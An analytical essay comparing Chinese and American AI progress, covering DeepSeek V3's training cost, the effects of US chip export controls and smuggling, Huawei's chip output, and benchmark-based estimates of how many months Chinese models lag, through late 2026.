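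It would be just as misleading to call $1 billion the cost of V3, because the same chips also served other models and the hedge fund. Many commentators mistakenly compared the cost of one DeepSeek training run with the total budgets of American companies. They should have compared one training run with another, or one company's total spending with another's.

### Was V3 cheaper than expected?

Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was seven to ten months older than V3. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability had been falling about fourfold a year, so he expected a model as good as Sonnet to cost a third to a quarter as much by January 2025. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models, by enough to halve the expected cost again. By his reckoning, V3 could have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet and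 still have been on the existing trend.

If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, V3 was about five times cheaper, a smaller drop than the trend predicted. Sonnet would have had to cost more than about $45 million for V3 to beat the trend. Amodei did not give the exact cost, but Epoch AI's compute estimates offer a rough check. Epoch estimates that training took 3.4 × 10^24 operations for V3 and 2.7 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost exactly eight times as many, though it labels the Sonnet figure speculative.

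The extra factor of two is the weakest step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than V3 at science and at fixing software, but V3 was well ahead in mathematics, and the two score about the same on Epoch's index. Without that factor, the trend predicts a model three or four times cheaper than Sonnet. If V3 cost an eighth as much as Sonnet, it would then be ahead of the trend by a factor of two or more.

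A comparison with Meta is harder for Amodei to explain. Meta reported using 30.8 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, on chips that calculate about as fast as DeepSeek's. V3 came out five months later, used about one-eleventh as many chip-hours and scores four points higher on Epoch's index. Amodei's trend would predict that chip-hours fell by less than half in that time. But Meta chose a simple dense design, so Llama was probably not the most efficient model an American company could have trained.

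Amodei also had an interest in the answer, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to argue for stricter export controls. But the public evidence fits the core of his argument reasonably well. V3 was much cheaper than the best open American model and perhaps somewhat cheaper than the trend among closed ones. The difference was a factor of a few, far below the hundredfold or more that people got by comparing $5.6 million with American budgets of billions. Amodei conceded that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

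## Did export controls hold Chinese labs back?

Export controls left Chinese labs with fewer and slower chips than they wanted, and the shortage was still severe in late 2026. Nobody has shown how many months this added to China's lag in models. When officials told Congress in 2023 and 2024 that the controls were working, they mostly meant that China was struggling to make chips, which is easier to check than the effect on its models.

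### What officials and experts told Congress

On 13 April 2023, Gregory Allen (2023), in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the controls should "in theory" hamper China's progress in AI. Allen ran the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. He said the October 2022 rules aimed to cut China off from the best AI chips, from the software and machines needed to make its own, and from the parts needed to build those machines. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, supplied 95% of China's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, so US rules could restrict most of its supply.

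But Allen warned that evasion was "significant and growing". Chipmaking machines are large and expensive and need regular servicing, so their makers can keep track of them. Chips are much easier to divert. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, was looking for smugglers mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. Allen asked for another $44.6 million a year for the bureau. In *Advanced Technology*, Allen (2023) repeated the request and the warning to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. Allen said China "too often succeeds" when it tries to evade the controls on chips.

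That July, Klon Kitchen was more confident. According to the House Armed Services Committee's record, he said the United States was managing to "meaningfully constrain" China's access to advanced GPUs. He gave no figures and suggested limiting Chinese cloud services next.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, also testified on 19 September, to the House Science Committee. Three weeks earlier Huawei had begun selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a "7-nanometre" chip made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. These labels refer to generations of manufacturing, with smaller numbers for newer ones. The controls were supposed to keep Chinese factories from making chips at 14 nanometres or below. Raimondo said that she had seen no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. She was careful to say "at scale", since a factory may be able to make an advanced chip but have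 to throw away much of its output.

In December, Thea Kendler (2023), an assistant secretary of commerce, told a House subcommittee in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part II* that the controls were "having an impact". She noted that China's only maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, had made no major advance since reaching 90 nanometres, and that SMIC had removed 14-nanometre manufacturing from the list of services on its website. The SMIC example is weak. Huawei's phone had been on sale for more than three months by then, so SMIC was evidently making more advanced chips than it advertised, and it may have edited the list to attract less attention.

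Alan Estevez, Kendler's superior, acknowledged to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2024 that SMIC had "potentially" broken American law by making the chip. A month later, Raimondo said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the chip was "years behind" American ones, and took this as a sign that the controls were working. She was describing a phone chip, while Ding's similar phrase, "years, not months", was about AI models.

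### The rules, in order

The first rules, of 7 October 2022, restricted AI chips based on their computing speed and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. To measure computing speed, BIS multiplied the trillions of operations a chip does each second by the number of bits in each number it works on. It now calls the result total processing performance (TPP). The rules covered a chip only if its TPP reached 4,800 and it could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's H100, the best AI chip of 2022, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

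The A800 and H800 are versions of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips that the company could legally sell to China. They have the same AI calculating speed as the originals but exchange data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, which ended those sales. It also limited "performance density", or performance relative to chip area, because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips that each fell under the limit. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, or 15% of the H100's, but with faster memory. A chip running a model for users often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so the H20 was much better at running models than at training them.

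After that, the rules changed direction several times. David Feith told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that policy had drifted (*AI and the American Dream*). Feith worked on technology policy in Donald Trump's National Security Council and wants stricter controls.

| Date | Change | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips and chipmaking machines | They can buy the A800 and H800 |
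| October 2023 | BIS drops the connection test and limits performance density | They can buy the H20 |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | None in practice |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20 | They lose the best chip still on legal sale |
| May 2025 | It stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule | Their foreign subsidiaries can apparently buy top chips |
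| July 2025 | It allows the H20 again | Legal sales can resume |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | It allows the H200, with a separate review of each application | The first deliveries reach China in August 2026 |
| May 2026 | BIS states that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences | They lose the route through subsidiaries |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts large-scale rental of chips abroad | Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence |

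By January 2026, the US government was willing to let China buy the H200, a better chip than any it had banned in 2022. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

### How DeepSeek worked around the H800's limits

On the low-precision numbers used in AI, an H800 calculates as fast as an H100. Its slower connection to other chips still matters, because a model as large as V3 does not fit on one chip. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over many chips in many servers, so each token had to travel to its chosen experts and back. According to the engineers, this would have taken about as long as the calculations. If the chips had done one and then the other, they would have sat idle around half the time.

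The engineers hid most of that delay by having each chip calculate for one batch of text while another batch's data was in transit. To do this, they divided the model's layers among groups of chips and fed in batches from both ends at once. They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. They also restricted each token to experts in at most four servers, so its data crossed the slow network once per server and then reached several experts over the faster links inside. During training, they avoided splitting a single layer's calculations between chips, a common technique that depends heavily on fast links.

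Not all of this was a response to export controls. The slowest connection was the network between servers, at about 50 gigabytes a second for each chip. Clusters of H100s typically use the same kind of network, so most of these tricks would help an American company too.

The H800's slower connections between chips seem to have mainly created extra engineering work for DeepSeek rather than slowed training, since the chips training V3 ran at about a third of their peak speed, which is ordinary. This suggests that the 2022 limit on connection speed was badly designed. It is much weaker evidence about the 2023 limits, which would have prevented DeepSeek from buying those chips.

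### Signs of a shortage

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He thought weaker model design and training methods doubled the requirement, and poorer use of data doubled it again. Export controls didn't cause these inefficiencies, but a lab that needs four times the compute suffers more from any shortage of chips. DeepSeek's V3 model, released five months later, suggests that the company had closed much of this gap in methods.

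A company that is behind can use a chip shortage as an excuse, so Liang's complaint needs independent support, and there is a fair amount from 2026. Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in October in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that, a month earlier, Huawei had put off selling AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China.

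Estimates of national compute also suggest that China is short of it. Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes as a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million. He also cited the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which expected American production in 2026 to equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that is around 17 million, more than eight times China's stock, though American companies sell some of that production abroad.

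Both totals are rough, because peak speed excludes the effects of memory and software, and the number of smuggled chips is uncertain. Even so, the totals would have to be wrong by a very large factor for China to have as much compute as the United States.

### Stockpiles, rented chips and smuggling

Chinese companies had several ways to ease the shortage. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, bought about 10,000 A100s before the first rules, and others bought the chips that Nvidia designed to comply with those rules. When Kitchen and Raimondo testified, Chinese labs could still legally buy the H800, which was nearly as good as the H100 for training. Kitchen's "meaningfully constrain" was therefore premature, although the October 2023 rules made it more accurate.

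A Chinese company could also rent American chips in Malaysia, or even in Virginia, without moving them across a border. Ding mentioned this to senators in 2023, and Feith complained in June 2026 that officials had acknowledged the loophole for years without closing it.

On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule limiting Chinese companies' remote access to GPUs. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply chips for a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP, so a foreign data centre renting a similar cluster to a Chinese company would far exceed the threshold. The rule also covers groups of linked data centres, which makes it harder to avoid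 the limit by dividing up a cluster. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

Those five countries are on the list because of smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggling, which Feith cited, ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Even the lowest figure is more than 140 times the number of chips in V3's training cluster. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that American investigators also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips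 to China. Neither case had led to a conviction by then. Allen had no total for smuggling in 2023, but the later estimates support his warning.

Feith used the same smuggling as evidence that the controls were "biting". Smuggling does show that the controls made chips scarcer, because few people would take such risks for chips they could easily buy. But every smuggled chip also reduces the shortage, so the amount of smuggling shows how far Chinese companies have been able to undo the controls' effect.

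DeepSeek's efficiency is also ambiguous evidence of whether export controls held it back. V3 was cheap to train for its quality, so a chip shortage clearly did not prevent good work. But a lab that can do this much with 2,000 chips could presumably do more with 20,000. DeepSeek also published its methods, so competitors with more chips could adopt them.

### How large is the chip gap now?

Feith told senators that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's newest chip at the time, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Feith took the ratios from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which also argues for keeping the controls.

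Huawei also makes far fewer chips. The Institute for Progress expected it to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or about 1–2% of American production. Somala and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimated a smaller gap in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, with Huawei producing roughly 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. They attributed much of the gap to the controls, which block the main ways for Huawei to expand.

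The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic industry could supply. By then it will matter more that each Huawei chip is slow, because Huawei cannot get the machines needed to make chips with the newest methods.

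In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and worked out how much heat these could remove, which indicates how much power the computers can use. Blurred fans and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running. They then assumed that Huawei had filled the racks with whatever chips it had been selling about four months earlier.

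Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Only two other Chinese sites that Epoch AI reviewed seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has today.

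Horinger is still a very large computer. If its chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s, it could repeat V3's main training run in about a day and a half. China has enough compute to train a model that would have been excellent in 2024. The shortage makes it harder to match the much larger amounts of compute that American companies now use for training, experiments and serving customers.

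Beijing's own import restrictions account for part of the chip shortage in 2026. The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to make those companies less dependent on American technology. The first chips arrived only in August, under Chinese import licences issued case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval, according to Reuters (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, AsiaOne, 2026). By Epoch AI's estimates, they had nearly as much computing power as all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips to China and gave no reason.

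### DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend 950

Beijing is betting that Chinese chips will become good enough. DeepSeek offered some support for this on 1 December, when it released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). DeepSeek said the Huawei system was already handling large-scale user traffic.

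The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published the operating figures in *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). On servers with the Ascend 950DT, half of all requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and the rest of each answer appeared at about 138 tokens a second. These are good speeds for users, especially as the average request contained 98,000 tokens. However, the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of that input, as often happens when a user continues a long conversation. Each chip could handle 930,000 input tokens a second including stored ones, but only 26,000 new ones.

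The figures are DeepSeek's own and concern inference, or running a finished model. Training is harder because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and software faults do more damage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for some years. There are claims to the contrary. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, for example, the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

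Opponents of export controls could say that the controls created this competitor. Feith answered that argument in June by pointing out that China had also pursued self-reliance in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, where it faced no comparable American controls. This is a good reason to think that Huawei would have built AI chips anyway. It is less clear that DeepSeek would have spent its engineers' time making those chips work if it could have bought as many Nvidia chips as it wanted.

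### The counterfactual problem

That disagreement is about what would have happened without the controls, and the same difficulty applies to models. The effect of the controls on China's lag is

effect = L₁ − L₀

where L₁ is the lag with the controls and L₀ is what the lag would have been without them. Evaluators can measure only L₁.

R1 was about four months behind OpenAI's first reasoning model. If it would have been one month behind without export controls, the controls added three months, but if it would have been four months behind anyway, they added nothing. Neither a capable Chinese model nor a long lag is therefore enough to show whether the controls worked. China's lag shrank from 25 months with GPT-3, before the first chip rules, to four months with R1. This is more likely because Chinese companies invested much more after ChatGPT and had more published work to learn from than because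 the controls helped them catch up.

Dario Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year. If so, a rough calculation suggests that a lab with k times less compute than its rival should reach the same level log₄(k) years later, assuming the two are otherwise equal. Half the compute would mean a delay of six months, a quarter would mean a year, and a tenth would mean about 20 months.

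By this formula, R1's four-month lag would correspond to only 1.6 times less compute, but the compute gap between the two countries is far larger. Chinese labs must have made up for the rest, perhaps by following published research, training on American models' answers or concentrating their chips on fewer projects. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments that fail. So we can't use the formula to find L₀, but it suggests that Chinese labs could have a real shortage of compute and still be only a few months behind.

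The best evidence would come from inside Chinese labs, such as a list of training runs they cancelled or shrank for lack of chips. Outsiders rarely see this, but they could compare chip prices. If a restricted chip costs much more in China than elsewhere, buyers there are short of it, and the size of the premium gives some idea of how severe the shortage is.

Comparing Chinese companies with each other would also help show whether a lack of compute is holding their models back. Several large Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s in 2026, about five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. If compute is the main constraint, those companies should gain on Chinese rivals with fewer chips within a year or so. If they do not, talent, data or management may matter more. This comparison is more informative than one with the United States because the companies share the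 same regulators and hire from the same universities. It is still imperfect because the companies that get chips also have more money.

Sudden rule changes are the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of export controls. The three-month block on the H20 in 2025 was probably too short to visibly affect models. The November 2026 rule is a more promising test, because data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If officials enforce it, companies that depend on rented chips abroad should fall behind those with plenty of chips at home.

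## How has the gap moved since R1?

Chinese models fell further behind after R1, then regained some ground in 2026. R1 trailed by up to four months when it came out in January 2025. The best Chinese models of April 2026 trailed by five to eight months, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed by four to six months in July. Some leaderboards show a much smaller gap. On one, users preferred Kimi K3 to every American model for building web pages, although it was far behind in advanced mathematics and hacking.

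### DeepSeek's updates and Kimi K2 Thinking

DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May 2025 and released V3.1 on 21 August, according to its release list (DeepSeek, 2026). METR, a research organisation, tested the company's models on software tasks to estimate their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024, a lag of roughly half a year.

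The forum user louismegatron argued from METR's data in *louismegatron's Shortform* that a Chinese model could match the best American one by trying twice, and still cost less. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 40% chance becomes 64% with two attempts. This gain depends on the attempts being independent and on somebody being able to tell which one worked. Retrying also doesn't help with tasks that the model never solves.

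On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all the benchmarks. The gap was largest in software and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. One of the American models performed about as well as V3.1 and was 35% cheaper to use on average.

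CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's models "lag behind". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the same announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores support Lutnick's claim in some fields but not in others. The table gives them in per cent, along with those of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November and CAISI tested the same month.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | V3.1 | R1 |
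|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
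| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 was far behind at hacking but only about a point behind on MMLU-Pro. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 scored 12 percentage points higher than V3.1, solving about 22% more tasks. These scores don't measure how far behind V3.1 was in time, and CAISI did not convert them into months.

The R1 column shows why developers' own figures call for caution. DeepSeek had reported 49.2% for R1 on SWE-Bench Verified, almost twice what CAISI measured, probably because the two gave the model different software tools.

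CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. The average gain across the eight benchmarks CAISI reported was small, about four percentage points, but K2 Thinking came out only 11 weeks after V3.1.

Kimi K2 Thinking's lag varied by field. It did worse than Opus 4, which was more than five months old, at hacking and at fixing software. It beat GPT-5, which was three months old, on one of the two mathematics tests. CAISI also found that the model was heavily censored in Chinese, agreeing with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points tested, compared with 7% in English. The model did well at mathematics and science despite this censorship, which several witnesses had expected to hold Chinese models back.

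### How can 2.7% and eight months both be true?

Figures from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which publishes a yearly survey of the field called the AI Index, seem to contradict CAISI's. HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU at the end of 2023, and by only 0.3 points a year later. On HumanEval, a programming test, the lead fell from 31.6 points to 3.7. Some of this was real progress, but the best models were also getting close to full marks on both tests, which left little room for a gap. On MMMU, a newer test that combines images and text, the American lead was still 8.1 points.

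The AI Index also uses Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes. In the 2025 edition, the best American model scored 1,385 and the best Chinese model scored 1,362, according to The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption*. The gap was 23 points, or 1.7%.

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) gives a smaller gap for the same month, February 2025, with OpenAI's o1 at 1,405 and R1 at 1,400. The newer edition used ratings that Arena had adjusted for the style of the answers, which may explain the difference. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The American lead had grown from 5 points (0.4%) to 39 points (2.7%), although Stanford HAI wrote that the gap "has effectively closed".

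A month later, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about 8 months behind. The two figures are compatible because 2.7% is a percentage of a rating with an arbitrary zero point. A 39-point lead means that users should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Both models can answer many everyday requests well, so users often have little reason to prefer either. CAISI's tests included long programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, on which the models differ more.

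Stanford's ratings also imply a rough time lag. The top American rating rose 98 points from February 2025 to March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point lead equals about five months. The choice of Chinese model and of tests could easily account for the remaining three months.

Arena ratings also have weaknesses. Stanford HAI cites research that found companies could test several versions of a model on the site, and that some could get more access to its data than others. A high rating may therefore come partly from a company adapting its model to Arena's users.

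### What was new about Kimi K3?

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Like DeepSeek-V3, K3 is a mixture of experts, but it has about four times as many parameters and uses nearly three times as many per token. In most layers, the router picks 16 of 896 experts. K3 became the largest known open-weight model when Moonshot published the weights.

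Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks. According to the newsletter article *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only one week before K3, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 about five weeks before K3.

But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent (carrying out a task over many steps with software tools). None tested hacking, biology or very long documents, and scaling01 thought none was a serious test of mathematics. Moonshot acknowledged in its technical report that K3 was still a little behind the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

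Outside tests were much less even.

| Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end code | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 57 | 60 (Fable 5) |
| Epoch's capability index | 155.5 (preliminary, unofficial) | 160 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 39% | Close to 90% (the best) |
| ExploitBench | 32% | 76% (average of the strongest) |

K3's admirers cited the Arena result most. In April the previous version, K2.6, had ranked only sixth in this kind of coding, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* (2026). The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that K3 was the first Chinese model to come top. Its 48-point lead over Fable 5 implies that users would prefer K3's web pages about 57% of the time.

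K3 solved fewer than half as many problems as the best American models on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a set of expert-level math problems. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into working attacks. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never achieved this, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The 76% average score in the table comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

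K3 did better on UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. On average, it also got further than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison with them shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

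### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

K3's release persuaded some well-informed people that China had caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported his view that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models were six to eight months behind. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) was more careful, warning on launch day that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliable K3 was in real work.

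Much of the disagreement comes from the use of two different indexes. One, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, averages a fixed set of benchmarks. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports scores on this index of 57 for K3, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5. On the same index, scaling01 placed K3 between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old, so the lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

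K3's score on Epoch's index fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Comparing the US and Chinese trend lines gives a lag of about six months. K3's score was scaling01's own calculation, based on the few results then available.

The Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI indexes usually agree closely. From K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 expected it to score about 158.3 on Epoch's, but its benchmark results gave 155.5. The 2.8-point difference is within the margin of error. If the difference is real, it equals more than two months of progress at the frontier, which Epoch AI found was advancing by 14 points a year.

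A likely reason is that agent tasks and short coding tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is especially good at those. Someone choosing a model for such work could reasonably trust that index. But Fedasiuk's claim was about frontier AI in general, and the results in mathematics and hacking count heavily against it.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion in *On Kimi K3*, estimating the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six. He expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because testers ran it at maximum effort, which uses far more tokens than American models typically need. He also wrote that "the months are denser now", because models improve more each month than they used to. A six-month lag in 2026 is therefore a bigger difference in ability than it was in 2023.

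### DeepSeek V4.1 and the autumn of 2026

DeepSeek's next important release was V4.1 Flash, a small, cheap model introduced on 10 September (DeepSeek, 2026). It has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion of them to read each token and 16 billion to write one. Using fewer for reading saves a lot of computation, because an agent typically reads much more text than it writes. According to DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash did better than the larger V4 Pro, which the company began to phase out.

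DeepSeek also reported that V4.1 Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on some benchmarks. Franzen (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* that early outside tests pointed to good performance for the price "rather than a clean intelligence lead". GPT-5.6 Sol was two months old by then, so beating it on some tests would not show that DeepSeek had reached the frontier.

In November, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, inferred from a developer's private test that DeepSeek was quietly trying out a larger model, V4.1 Pro. The model answering requests for V4 Pro passed 32 of 50 tasks, up from 24 for August's version. But the developer may have been testing V4.1 Flash, because DeepSeek had announced that it would send all V4 Pro requests to that model from 14 September.

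Estimates of the gap differed widely that autumn. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put China's shortfall at 10–15% on average over the year to spring 2026, then 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the figure was about 3% after V4.1 Flash. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying from American models.

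### Widening, steady or closing?

Whether the gap has widened or narrowed since R1 depends on the measure. For Epoch's index, the table gives the months since the release of the American models that scored just above and just below the Chinese one.

| Measure | Readings | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, months | 1–4 (R1, January 2025); 5–8 (Kimi K2.6, April 2026); 4–5 (Kimi K3, July 2026) | Longer after R1, then shorter |
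| Epoch's index, points | 3 (R1); 7.5, then nearly 11 (Kimi K2.6); about 4.5 (Kimi K3) | Wider, then narrower |
| CAISI, months | 8 (V4 Pro, April 2026); 6 (GLM-5.2, June 2026) | Perhaps shorter |
| Arena, all text | 0.4% (February 2025); 2.7% (March 2026) | Wider |
| Artificial Analysis, months | About 3 on the trend line; about 1.5 for Kimi K3 | Closing |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | 10–15%; 9% (May 2026); 6% (June); about 3% (September) | Closing |

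The time lags deserve the most weight because they use broad sets of tests and do not depend on an arbitrary zero point. They have stayed close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025. The improvement since April 2026 is based on very few models, and, as Mowshowitz pointed out, K3's score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

Comparisons between open and closed models show a similar lag. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a lag of four months, up slightly from three the previous October. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported the same lag for Chinese open-weight models, citing a Mozilla study.

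### Stronger models that American labs have not released

These measures all compare released models, so they leave out any better model that a company keeps to itself. For example, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and the company announced it on 7 April as part of a programme called Glasswing. Ordinary customers could not use a model of similar ability until Fable 5 came out in June, about 15 weeks after the staff got access to Mythos Preview.

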